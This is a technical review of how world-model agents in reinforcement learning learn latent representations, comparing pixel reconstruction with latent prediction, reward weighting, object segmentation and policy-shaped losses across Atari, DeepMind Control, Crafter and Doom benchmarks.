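Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues (2020) built an agent on this idea, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. DBC draws pairs of stored frames, encodes them as $z_i$ and $z_j$, and minimises

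$$\Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

A learned dynamics model $\hat{P}$ predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent, and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. The bar means that this loss doesn't adjust the latents fed to the dynamics model. The loss trains the distance between the two latents to match the bisimulation distance between the two frames, and soft actor-critic learns a policy from the latents.

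DBC's weakness is its reliance on reward. If the agent has never earned any, all the reward differences are zero, and an encoder can minimize the loss by mapping every frame to the same point. The distance also depends on the current policy. Suppose a game hides a key that opens a door to a large reward, and the agent has never picked it up. Frames with and without the key lead to the same rewards under that policy, so DBC may merge them, although a better policy would need to tell them apart.

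### Latent prediction and collapse

Latent prediction provides a training signal at every step, whether or not the agent earns any reward. The model predicts the encoder's output for the next frame from the history and the action, with a loss such as

$$L = \lVert g(h_t, a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the predictor and $h_t$ a summary of the past. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are models of this type. If a texture flickers unpredictably, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving the texture out, whereas a pixel loss would push the decoder to draw it.

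The same freedom leads to collapse, as it did in LeWorldModel without its Gaussian penalty. Researchers have several other ways to prevent it:

- A contrastive loss requires the prediction to be closer to the true next latent than to the latents of other frames. A constant latent can't satisfy it. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, point out that this often requires large training batches.
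- A stopped gradient treats the target $f(x_{t+1})$ as fixed, so the loss moves the prediction towards the target and never the target towards the prediction. A constant latent still has zero loss, but training tends not to end up there if the predictor learns fast enough to keep up with the encoder.
- Batch normalization rescales each feature to have the same mean and spread across a batch of frames, so a feature can't easily take the same value in all of them.
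- A redundancy-reduction loss requires each feature of the prediction to follow the matching feature of the target and no other.

A loss of the last type, called Barlow Twins, appears in two of the agents below. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between feature $i$ of the prediction and feature $j$ of the target. The loss is

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2.$$

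A constant feature correlates with nothing, so its $C_{ii}$ is 0 and it adds 1 to the loss. Two features that carry the same information have a $C_{ij}$ near 1 and add to the second sum, which has a small weight $\alpha$.

Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the latent keeps the right information. The target is the encoder's own output, so if the encoder misses the ball in Pong, a latent without the ball can match the target perfectly. Only the reward and value losses can then correct the omission. A pixel loss includes an error for the missing ball, even if that error is small.

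### Dreamer without its decoder

Hafner and colleagues blocked DreamerV2's image gradients without adding another training signal in their place. Several later agents keep most of Dreamer but replace the pixel loss with another target, which gives a much fairer test of training without pixel reconstruction.

Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer takes its main idea from MuZero. Its model predicts rewards, the end of the episode and the value of each state. It also predicts the action the agent has just taken, from the previous latent and the encoding of the new frame. This forces the encoder to represent what the agent's actions change, even when there is no reward. Action prediction alone would not make the encoder represent a ball in flight, which moves the same way whatever the agent does, so the value prediction has to do that. Batch normalization in one network prevents the latents from collapsing.

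On 20 DeepMind Control tasks, MuDreamer's mean return was 785 over three runs per task, against a published 740 for DreamerV3. Its gains included two tasks with small targets, including the harder reaching task (733 against 499), but it scored lower on others, such as spinning an object with a robot finger (604 against 819). On Atari 100k, its mean human-normalized score was higher than DreamerV3's (1.26 against 1.12), but its median was lower (0.43 against 0.49). Krull and Up N Down account for 0.13 of the difference in means, and the gains and losses in the other 24 games nearly cancel. In Pong and Breakout, where the ball is tiny, the two agents scored about the same (18 each in Pong, 34 against 31 in Breakout).

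Burchi and Timofte also trained a decoder on MuDreamer's latents without letting its gradients reach the rest of the network. On ordinary control tasks it reconstructed the images easily, so the latents still contained the image information without a pixel loss. Removing MuDreamer's value prediction cut the mean return to 629, removing its action prediction cut it to 648, and removing both cut it to 505. The decoder's images also got worse in most tasks. Among these versions of one agent, poor reconstruction went with low returns, probably because both result from a latent that has lost information.

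Crafter, where rewards are sparse, is a harder test. Dreamer-CDP splits Dreamer's encoder in two. One part turns each frame into a vector that depends only on that frame, and a predictor learns to guess this vector from the memory. To prevent collapse, Hauri and Zenke stop the gradient at the target and give the predictor a higher learning rate. DreamerPro, another decoder-free variant, groups frames into clusters and trains the model to assign shifted copies of a frame to the same cluster. The table gives means and standard deviations after a million steps.

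| Agent | Crafter score (%) | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP without latent prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2 | |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6 | |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL losses | 6.3 ± 1.9 | |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5 | |

The difference between the top two scores is within the noise ($p = 0.10$), and Hauri and Zenke took DreamerV3's figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning it. Dreamer-CDP trails on cumulative reward. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so Dreamer-CDP may unlock a few rare ones while collecting fewer common ones per episode. Overall, it appears to roughly match Dreamer. The row without latent prediction is Dreamer with the pixel loss removed, so it shows how much the replacement target contributes.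 Hauri and Zenke attribute MuDreamer's low score to Crafter's weak action signal. Value and action prediction were enough for Atari and robot control but not for this game, so the claim that other targets keep the needed information needs checking on each task.

### Small objects and fine detail without a decoder

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) uses the Barlow Twins loss to match Dreamer's latent to the encoder's output for the same frame. It reports scores close to DreamerV3's on 20 DeepMind Control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with five runs per task.

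They also built a benchmark, DMC-Subtle, which shrinks the important object in five control tasks. The ball in the ball-and-cup task is a twelfth of its original size, the pole on the cart a twentieth of its width, and the target for the reaching arm a third of its size. R2-Dreamer beat DreamerV3 and the other baselines by a wide margin, which Morihira and colleagues attribute to the pixel loss's bias towards large regions such as the background. The result is strong evidence that reconstruction is a poor way to preserve tiny objects in simple scenes. It is weaker evidence against reconstruction in general, because the team designed the benchmark around the weakness it expected to find, and the scenes have plain backgrounds and little other detail.

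Removing the decoder doesn't automatically protect small objects. Many decoder-free agents prevent collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each frame. When Morihira and colleagues added random shifts to R2-Dreamer, scores rose slightly on the standard control tasks but fell significantly on DMC-Subtle. They suggest that shifting distorts subtle details the task depends on.

Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, replace the decoder with a small transformer that predicts the encoder's output for the next frame, again with the Barlow Twins loss. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, matches DreamerV3 on the DeepMind Control tasks, where most agents are already close to the maximum score. It does much better on four "Rooms" tasks from DeepMind Lab, which take place in first-person 3D environments and require the agent to remember what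 it has seen. All the world models had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps. Nearly all the advantage disappeared when the transformer had to match the current frame instead of the next one, so predicting ahead seems to matter more than removing the decoder.

Bredis and colleagues also trained decoders on the frozen latents. In their examples, NE-Dreamer's latents kept the relevant object in the room from frame to frame. Dreamer's latents were trained with a pixel loss, but the object still appeared in them and then faded, even though the scene had not changed. However, the tasks mainly test long-term structure, and the team says it "remains open" whether decoder-free prediction can match reconstruction in tasks that need high visual fidelity.

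### Adding a pixel loss back

The claim that a pixel loss wastes capacity is the hardest to test, because capacity may not be scarce. A network as large as the biggest DreamerV3 might have room for both the background and the ball, and a static background takes up little of the latent. A decoder certainly makes training slower. On one walking task, Morihira and colleagues trained R2-Dreamer in 4.4 hours and their own version of Dreamer in 7.0.

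Two groups tested this view by adding a reconstruction loss to agents that work without one. One of them, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), added a decoder and a squared-error reconstruction loss to DC-MPC in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*. DC-MPC is a planning agent that turns each observation into a set of discrete codes and learns to predict the next codes and the reward. Reconstruction did not help in any of the control tasks they tried. In hard tasks, such as making a simulated dog run or a humanoid walk, it sharply reduced performance and could stop learning altogether.

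The inputs in this test were state vectors, not images. The dog's observation is 223 numbers describing its body, with no irrelevant background to encode, and its latent has 1,024 dimensions, so lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the harm from reconstruction. The balance between losses is a more likely explanation. Scannell and colleagues weighted all the losses equally, and they cite work suggesting that the weights need careful tuning. An error summed over 223 numbers could easily outweigh the error in a single reward. The experiment shows that a reconstruction loss can do harm, but it is weak evidence about images.

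Popovici, in a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, ran the closest equivalent with images, comparing plain MuZero with two extended versions on three games from Atari 100k. One version added a latent prediction loss with a stopped gradient. The other added a decoder trained to reproduce the next five frames from the model's predicted hidden states. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs in Pong and five in each of the other games.

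| Game | MuZero | With latent prediction | With pixel loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| Breakout | 65.8 (43.4 to 101.4) | 87.6 (70.5 to 104.7) | 44.6 (35.4 to 53.9) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) | 644 (549 to 741) |

The pixel loss never clearly helped. In Breakout, the worst run with latent prediction beat the best run with the pixel loss. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel loss and latent prediction each lowered the score by about 30%, so a target without pixels can also hurt performance. The intervals for Pong overlap heavily, and the plain agent's Breakout average was raised a lot by one run that scored 134.6, while the other four scored between 35 and 55.

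Scores depended heavily on the weight given to the pixel loss. In Pong, average scores ranged from −3.5 to 8.4 across six weights, with no steady trend. In Breakout, raising the weight from 2 to 16 cut the score from 44.6 to 20.6. Implementation details mattered even more. Popovici's plain MuZero scored 7.4 in Pong, while the EfficientZero team reported −6.7 for theirs, a larger difference than either added loss made at the standard weight.

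Popovici also looked at the decoder's images. Early in training, the decoder drew the static parts of the Pong screen, such as the score and the boundary lines. The paddles and the ball became clearer later but still had visible errors at the end.

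## The view that only errors on task-relevant pixels matter

Popovici's decoder probably drew the boundary lines of the Pong screen before the ball because squared error adds up over the whole frame and the lines cover many more pixels. Some researchers therefore still train with reconstruction but object to how it weights errors. If they are right, reconstruction quality should predict returns much better when it is measured only on the pixels that matter for the task. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) claims that reconstructing only the task-relevant parts of the image gives good representations, and that this is enough for robust performance in tasks with sparse rewards.

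### Averaging over the frame and over the ball

A 64 by 64 greyscale frame might contain a two-pixel ball that differs from its background by 0.6 on a 0 to 1 scale. One copy of the frame omits the ball but is otherwise perfect. Another keeps the ball, but every pixel is 0.02 too bright.

| Measure | Copy without the ball | Copy with the ball, too bright |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error summed over the frame | 0.72 | 1.64 |
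| MSE over the frame | 0.000176 | 0.0004 |
| PSNR over the frame | 37.55 dB | 33.98 dB |
| MSE over the ball's two pixels | 0.36 | 0.0004 |

As with the four-pixel ball, the copy without the ball has better whole-frame scores. Any uniform brightness error above 0.0133, a little over three steps on the 0 to 255 scale, scores worse than leaving the ball out. But over the ball's own pixels, the copy without the ball is 900 times worse.

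Both averages are versions of a weighted loss,

$$L_w = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$. Equal weights give the ordinary loss, and a weight of 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere gives the loss for the ball alone. In this example, a weight of 2.3 on the ball's pixels and 1 on the rest is enough to make the copy with the ball score better. Researchers have tried a ball-region loss of this kind in Pong. Zero weight for the background has a drawback, though. If the decoder draws a second ball somewhere else, the error over the true ball's pixels is still zero.

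### When an autoencoder encodes the ball

Ranking two finished reconstructions doesn't show which one training will produce. The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration, not measurements from a trained model.

If a VAE's decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with a variance of 1, the image loss is half the summed squared error, and leaving the ball out adds 0.36 nats per frame. To draw the ball, the decoder needs its position from the latent. If all 4,096 positions are equally likely, encoding the position adds $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ nats to the KL term. With a KL weight of 1, this is much more than the 0.36 nats that drawing the ball would remove, so the loss is lower without the ball. Encoding a rough position also raises the loss. Narrowing the ball down to two places adds 7.6 nats and reduces the image loss by only 0.18, because the decoder has to draw a faint ball in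 each place.

Tracking the ball adds far less to Dreamer's KL term if the model predicts the ball's motion, because the term penalises only what the model did not predict. Suppose the ball flies straight and bounces once every 20 frames on average, in one of two equally likely directions. Tracking it then takes $\ln 2 / 20 \approx 0.035$ nats per frame and saves 0.36. Storing the position the first time takes 8.3 nats, and speed and direction take somewhat more. But 24 frames of savings offset the 8.3, and training sequences are usually longer than that.

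This reduction depends on a predictor that has already learned how the ball moves, which it can learn only from latents that contain the ball. Early in training, the ball adds close to the full 8.3 nats in every frame. If the encoder leaves the ball out at that stage, the predictor never gets the data it needs to lower that number.

Lowering the KL weight reduces the penalty on each nat in the latent, so the plain VAE would encode the ball at any weight below $0.36/8.3 \approx 0.043$. Lowering the weight to that threshold is equivalent to assuming pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 instead of the original 1, which is the full range from black to white. The weight of 0.1 that Hafner and colleagues chose for DreamerV3's representation loss is still too high for a ball that jumps to a random place in every frame. Their floor exempts the first nat, but the other 7.3 add 0.73 to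 the loss, twice the amount that drawing the ball removes.

But a lower KL weight also lets irrelevant detail into the latent. Suppose a patch of 16 by 16 pixels flickers at random between two shades 0.2 apart. If the latent doesn't encode the shade, the decoder draws the one in between, which is wrong by 0.1 on all 256 pixels and adds 1.28 nats to the reconstruction loss. Encoding the shade takes only 0.69 nats. The latent therefore encodes the flicker at any KL weight below 1.85, which includes every weight low enough to encode the ball. Encoding the ball without the flicker requires a different loss, for example one that multiplies the error on the ball's pixels by more than 43.

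### Raising the weight of the reward loss

In a Dreamer agent the reward also shapes the latent, but its loss is much smaller than the image loss. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found it to be about a hundred times smaller in DreamerV2, and attributes the gap to the number of terms in each loss. The image loss sums 12,288 errors for each colour frame, while the reward loss is the error in a single number.

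Their remedy is to raise the weight of the reward loss and leave the pixel weights unchanged. With unit noise, failing to predict a reward of 1 adds 0.5 nats to the loss at the default weight and 50 at a weight of 100. If the reward depends on where a small ball is, encoding the ball can then lower the reward loss by much more than the 8.3 nats needed to encode it.

Ma and colleagues first set the weight by hand to 1, 10 or 100 on robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, and DreamerV2 learned much faster with the higher weights. To find out why, they trained agents on one fixed set of recorded experience. In a task where the arm must pull a lever up, the model with the default weight predicted that the lever moved with the arm even when the arm had not lifted it, and so it predicted the wrong rewards. Raising the weight to 100 corrected this. A probe could also predict the positions of the relevant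 objects from the latents more accurately.

Removing the image loss lowered the agent's performance and made its results more variable. It even made reward prediction less accurate. On held-out sequences, the mean squared error was 0.416 with the reward loss alone and 0.379 with both losses.

The best weight differed between tasks (100 for pulling the lever, 10 for pulling a handle sideways), so HarmonyDream learns the weights during training. It adds one trainable number $\sigma_i$ for each of the image, reward and KL losses and minimises

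$$\sum_i \left[ \frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1 + \sigma_i) \right].$$

A large loss raises its $\sigma_i$, which lowers its weight $1/\sigma_i$, and the logarithm stops $\sigma_i$ from growing without limit. If the image loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the weights settle at about 0.0099 and 0.62, so the reward loss is weighted about 62 times as heavily as the image loss. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps very small losses from getting enormous weights. For a reward loss of 0.01, it reduces the weight from 100 to 9.5.

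On two hard Meta-world tasks, pushing an object and assembling parts, HarmonyDream's success rates exceeded 75% and 90%, while plain DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. On Atari 100k, over five runs per game, adding the learned weights to DreamerV3 raised the mean human-normalized score from 1.08 to 1.37 and the median from 0.42 to 0.67. The Breakout score rose from 24 to 53 and the Gopher score from 4,936 to 13,043. Gopher alone accounts for about half of the rise in the mean, so the median is better evidence of a broad improvement.

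Ma and colleagues saw only small gains on Crafter and on most of the standard DeepMind Control tasks they tried, where the images are clean and the important objects are easy to see. This fits the view that the pixel loss does most harm when the relevant detail is small or the rest of the image is busy. HarmonyDream relies on the reward to indicate indirectly which pixels are relevant, so it needs rewards frequent enough to be informative.

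### Separate models for the task and the background

With a higher reward weight, a single latent still has to hold both the relevant and the irrelevant parts of the image. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, divide the work between two world models. Their agent, TIA, trains them together as follows:

1. A task model and a distractor model each encode the frame into a state of their own, $s^+$ and $s^-$.
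2. Each model decodes an image, and a learned mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 mixes the two: $\hat{x} = M \odot \hat{x}^+ + (1 - M) \odot \hat{x}^-$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image loss compares the mixture with the real frame.
3. The task model learns to predict the reward from $s^+$. A separate network tries to predict the reward from $s^-$, and the distractor model learns to make that prediction fail.
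4. The distractor model also learns to reconstruct the whole frame alone. Without this loss it could hold no information at all and leave the task model to draw everything.
5. The policy trains in imagination using only the task model.

Fu and colleagues tested the design in a simple environment where the agent moves a blue block to a red target among similar-looking distractor blocks. With one distractor, TIA and Dreamer earned about the same return (246 and 243). With two, TIA still earned 246 with a spread of 2, while Dreamer fell to 217 with a spread of 29. Dreamer's reconstructions often showed a distractor in place of the blue block. A network predicting the reward from TIA's distractor state did no better than guessing the average reward, so the separation worked as intended.

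TIA also beat Dreamer on control tasks with videos playing in the background. On six Atari games run for 100 million steps, TIA clearly improved on DreamerV2 in three: Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. But the researchers chose games in which model-based agents were known to do badly, and TIA's distractor model added 12 million parameters to DreamerV2's 20 million. The Atari results show that TIA can help in games with cluttered screens, but they don't show how often it does.

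TIA needs a careful balance between its two models. If the distractor model takes over the reconstruction, the task model loses the relevant objects and the policy ends up close to random. If the task model takes over, TIA becomes an ordinary Dreamer with a smaller network. The same weights worked for all six Atari games, but on the control tasks Fu and colleagues had to tune them for each domain. They also expect performance to drop when rewards are very sparse, because TIA relies on the reward to separate relevant features from distractors.

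TIA still weights every pixel equally in the image loss. Drawing the two-pixel ball therefore still lowers that loss by 0.36 nats, and only the reward further pushes the task model to encode it. This may be why TIA could not overcome the effect of video backgrounds on cart-pole and ball-in-cup, two tasks with small or thin objects.

### Object features from segmentation

A more direct remedy is to give each important object its own part of the latent. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley et al., 2025) adds object features to STORM, a transformer-based world-model agent. A person first marks the key objects in six frames of an Atari game, such as the ball and two paddles in Pong. Cutie, an existing segmentation network trained on natural videos, then tracks those objects through the game. It works on frames enlarged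 to 420 by 320 pixels, where a small ball is much easier to find than at 64 by 64.

For each object, Cutie outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. The new agent, OC-STORM, compresses each vector into its own discrete latent, and the ordinary 64 by 64 frame into another. The transformer relates the latents to one another within each time step and then models each one over time. The reconstruction loss covers the object vectors as well as the frame, so the ball contributes 2,048 numbers to the loss instead of only two pixels out of 4,096. The policy learns in imagination from all the latents.

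The table compares OC-STORM with plain STORM on Atari 100k, with five runs per game. Zhang and colleagues split the 26 games into 13 where the segmentation network reliably found every relevant object and 13 where it did not.

| | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human-normalized score | 1.142 | 1.348 |
| Median human-normalized score | 0.425 | 0.438 |
| Mean, all objects detectable | 1.477 | 1.862 |
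| Mean, other games | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pong | 18 | 21 |
| Breakout | 41 | 52 |
| Krull | 6,522 | 9,715 |
| Gopher | 5,307 | 4,457 |
| Hero | 11,434 | 6,441 |

The gain came mostly in games where the network could find the objects, as the view predicts. But Krull alone accounts for more than half of the overall rise and the median hardly moved, so the evidence is weaker than the means suggest. The object features also lowered performance in some games. Gopher depends on the shape of tunnels in the ground, which a list of objects doesn't capture, and Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary frame as an input partly for this reason. Cutie can also lose track of objects when a scene contains several identical ones.

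They argue that Atari is a weak test because its graphics are so simple that STORM and DreamerV3 already model most games almost perfectly from pixels. So they also tested boss fights in Hollow Knight, a modern game with detailed, moving scenery. There, STORM reconstructed the background accurately but missed the player and the boss. After 100,000 samples, or about three hours of play, OC-STORM had a higher average return than STORM against all six bosses, with three runs each. Its win rate was higher against one boss (48% versus 5%) and another (100% versus 67%), but lower against a third (55% versus 70%). Neither agent won a fight against the hardest boss with that much data.

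The form of the object features also mattered. Feeding Cutie's outlines to STORM as masks instead of vectors gave a mean of 1.07, slightly below plain STORM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the masks' low resolution, which loses small details, and their noisy edges, which are hard to predict. A mask can therefore be a poor training target even when it marks the task-relevant pixels.

### Predicting embeddings as well as pixels

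Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025), in *Small Features Matter*, keep DreamerV3 and its pixel loss and add a second loss, without using a mask or a reward weight. The second loss is for predicting how the frame's embedding, the vector that the image encoder computes, changes over time. If one feature of this vector stands for the ball's position and another for the background's brightness, an error in either can weigh the same in this loss, however many pixels each affects.

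As in other forms of latent prediction, the target is the encoder's own output, so the encoder still needs the pixel and reward losses to learn to represent the ball. Ikram and colleagues tested the agent on Atari 100k and on control tasks with visual distractions. They report significant improvements in sample efficiency and stability, but their abstract gives no scores to compare with those of HarmonyDream or OC-STORM.

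*Learning Transformer-based World Models* (2025) argues that predicting only the next latent makes too little use of a transformer. Its agent, TWISTER, instead uses a related contrastive loss on the features of future frames, given the actions in between. In a game with a fixed background, a ball's position is one of the few things that differ between frames, so a contrastive loss rewards preserving it more than a pixel loss does. But a score display also differs between frames, so the loss may favour preserving that as well.

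### Deciding what is relevant

The main objection to this view is that someone must know in advance which pixels matter. That is easy in Pong, but an agent that has to learn many unfamiliar tasks can't rely on a person to mark the right objects. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) present Segmentation Dreamer, an agent that reconstructs a copy of the frame with everything irrelevant masked out. They assume that a designer can easily name the relevant parts, which they consider reasonable for robots but possibly not for Atari.

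Kim and colleagues also reduce the human effort. When a simulator can't supply exact masks, a segmentation network learns to produce them from 1, 5 or 10 examples, though a person still has to choose what to mark in them. The world model also predicts a mask, and where the two masks disagree in a way that suggests the segmentation network wrongly removed something, the agent ignores the pixel loss. Without that step, errors in the learned masks sometimes destabilised training. With exact masks, Segmentation Dreamer could do as well amid distractions as an agent trained without any, and the version with learned masks often matched it.

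Zhang and colleagues reply that marking objects is like telling a player the rules of a game. They see no reason to withhold this information from an agent, since people often struggle with a new game until someone explains it, and rewards alone may be too sparse to convey the rules. Their defence of a practical method is sensible, but in making it they concede that relevance comes from outside the agent.

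HarmonyDream and TIA use the reward to learn what is relevant, but choosing the best action may require more information than predicting the reward. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that has to move forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the position of every limb. A latent that contains only what predicts the immediate reward would therefore lack information needed to choose actions, which is one reason TIA still reconstructs the image.

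Gradients offer a signal closer to what the agent needs. An earlier method, VaGraM, weights a model's errors by how strongly the estimated value depends on each part of the state. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, apply this idea to images and use the policy instead of the value, on the grounds that choosing an action may take finer information than judging a situation. Their method, PSP, computes how much the policy's action $a$ would change if each pixel $x_j$ changed slightly. These gradients are noisy, so a segmentation network divides the frame into objects and PSP averages over each object:

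$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S(i)|} \sum_{j \in S(i)} \left| \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} \right|, \qquad w_i = 0.9\,\frac{N W_i}{\sum_k W_k} + 0.1,$$

where $S(i)$ is the object containing pixel $i$ and $N$ is the number of pixels. The weights $w_i$ then multiply the squared errors in DreamerV3's image loss.

For the two-pixel ball, the method is powerful but circular. If the policy depends only on the ball, each ball pixel gets a weight of about 1,843, and leaving the ball out adds about 660 nats to the loss instead of 0.36. If the policy has not yet learned to use the ball, the weight is 0.1 and leaving the ball out adds only 0.036 nats, so the latent is even less likely to contain the ball that the policy needs to learn about. The constant 0.1 is meant to prevent this. Hutson and colleagues found that without some reconstruction of the less important regions, the model and the policy can both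 get stuck in a bad solution. Gradients are also close to random at the start of training, when an even weighting is safer.

The averaging step could cause trouble for very small objects. PSP prompts its segmentation network with a grid of 256 points, one for every 16 pixels of a 64 by 64 frame. A two-pixel ball can fall between the points, and its gradient may then be averaged with that of a much larger region. Hutson and colleagues tested PSP on running and standing tasks with large bodies, where this is unlikely to matter. When the backgrounds were distracting but the model could predict them perfectly, PSP did about twice as well as the other agents, but there were only three runs per task and the results varied a lot between runs.

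A network with attention learns how much to use each part of its input when it makes a prediction. OC-STORM uses attention to predict rewards from all the object latents and the frame latent together. When Zhang and colleagues also used an attention network for the policy, it learned to return the ball in Pong as quickly as the ordinary policy network but learned to score much more slowly. They kept the ordinary network for the policy.

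Even a correct list of relevant objects can be a poor guide to what the latent should contain. Zhang and colleagues removed objects one at a time from a version of OC-STORM that received only object features. Scores fell sharply when they removed the object the player controls, and tracking more objects usually helped. But tracking some objects seemed to lower scores, such as the brick wall in Breakout, even though the player earns points by breaking its bricks. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happens because the segmentation network treats the whole wall as one object and barely detects the loss of a single brick.

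## Whether losing small objects lowers game scores

An encoder can drop a small object with little increase in squared-error loss. This may not lower the agent's score, because the agent may not need the object or may play badly even when the encoder keeps it. Games are a good place to check, since their balls, projectiles, pickups and enemies often determine the score while covering only a few pixels.

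### Monsters and fireballs in Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber noticed in 2018 that their autoencoder for Doom reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which is irrelevant to the task. Their autoencoder for CarRacing missed road tiles, which earn the reward, but the driving agent still solved the game.

In the Doom task, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task. As in CarRacing, the VAE and the recurrent network learned from random play, but here the recurrent network also predicted whether the agent dies. The controller learned entirely inside this model.

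The VAE often got the number of monsters wrong, yet the controller survived 1,092 ± 556 steps in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the model being noisier and harder to survive in than the game. It probably also helped that the agent only has to dodge fireballs, which doesn't require an exact count of the monsters.

Missing fireballs did far more damage. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. The controller receives the recurrent network's memory as input, which makes it easier to find movements that push the model into states where its predictions are wrong.

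How often this happens depends on a setting called the temperature. The network predicts a mixture of several possible next latents, and the temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At a low temperature, the network almost always picks a likely outcome. If monsters are more likely to hold their fire than to shoot in any given frame, they almost never shoot.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
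|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model generated a room without fireballs, and the controller that practised there got a nearly perfect score. In the real game, the controller did slightly worse than random play. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made the model harder to exploit, but at 1.3 the model was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

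The rows differ only in sampling temperature. They all use the same VAE, so its reconstructions would get the same fidelity score at every temperature, while the score in the real game ranges from 193 to 1,092. The model loses the fireballs when it predicts the next latent, and a test that encodes and decodes single frames can't detect that.

### Reading objects from the latent

An object can therefore be lost when the encoder compresses the frame or later, during imagination. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) used probes to test for each kind of loss separately. They built an environment called NoisyShape, in which a geometric shape appears over randomly chosen video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, and its position is random at every step. They used the probes to predict these properties from the latent of a newly encoded frame,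 and again after 15 imagined steps without new frames.

Just after encoding, the probes could read the shape's position from DreamerV3's latent almost exactly. The model's pixel loss had made the encoder record this position, even though it was unpredictable and useless for predicting anything else. By the end of the 15 imagined steps, the probes could no longer reliably tell which shape it was, which was the information that mattered. Zhang and colleagues blame the pixel loss for filling the latent with background content that the dynamics model cannot predict.

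Removing the decoder didn't solve the problem. R2-Dreamer, which did very well on shrunken objects in plain scenes, lost information as early as the encoding step. Zhang and colleagues think its training loss provides little useful signal when the background is random.

Their agent, StarWM, keeps the decoder but limits what the pixel loss can put into the latent. An attention module selects which regions of the frame enter the latent. It learns by predicting which action the agent took between two frames and by distinguishing consecutive frames from random ones. The decoder reconstructs the selected regions from the latent and everything else from a separate code that the agent discards during imagination. StarWM kept colour, shape and size almost perfectly over the 15 steps and mostly left out the random position. When the object followed a predictable path instead, it kept the position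 too.

NoisyShape has no rewards, so these results can't show how much losing this information would lower game scores. They do show that a model trained with a pixel loss can encode an object accurately in a single frame but lose it during imagined rollouts.

### More tokens per frame in IRIS

The IRIS agent, introduced in *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), links reconstruction to scores more directly because its policy sees only reconstructed images. Its autoencoder turns each 64 by 64 frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, or 144 bits. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens, the decoder turns them into an image, and the policy chooses its action from that image. Even in the real game, each frame passes through the autoencoder before the policy sees it.

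In the maze game Alien, the autoencoder with 16 tokens per frame often erased the player's character, swapped colours and put rewards in the wrong places. With 64 tokens, the reconstructions were correct. Micheli and colleagues trained the agent with both settings on three games.

| Game | Random play | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 420 | 570 | 7,128 |
| Asterix | 210 | 854 | 1,890 | 8,503 |
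| Bank Heist | 14 | 53 | 283 | 753 |

All three human-normalized scores rose, from 0.05 to 0.36 in Bank Heist and from 0.08 to 0.20 in Asterix, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 in Alien, even though the images given to the policy now showed the player's character. Micheli and colleagues conclude that Alien is hard to learn regardless of how the images look, since other agents also do badly on it.

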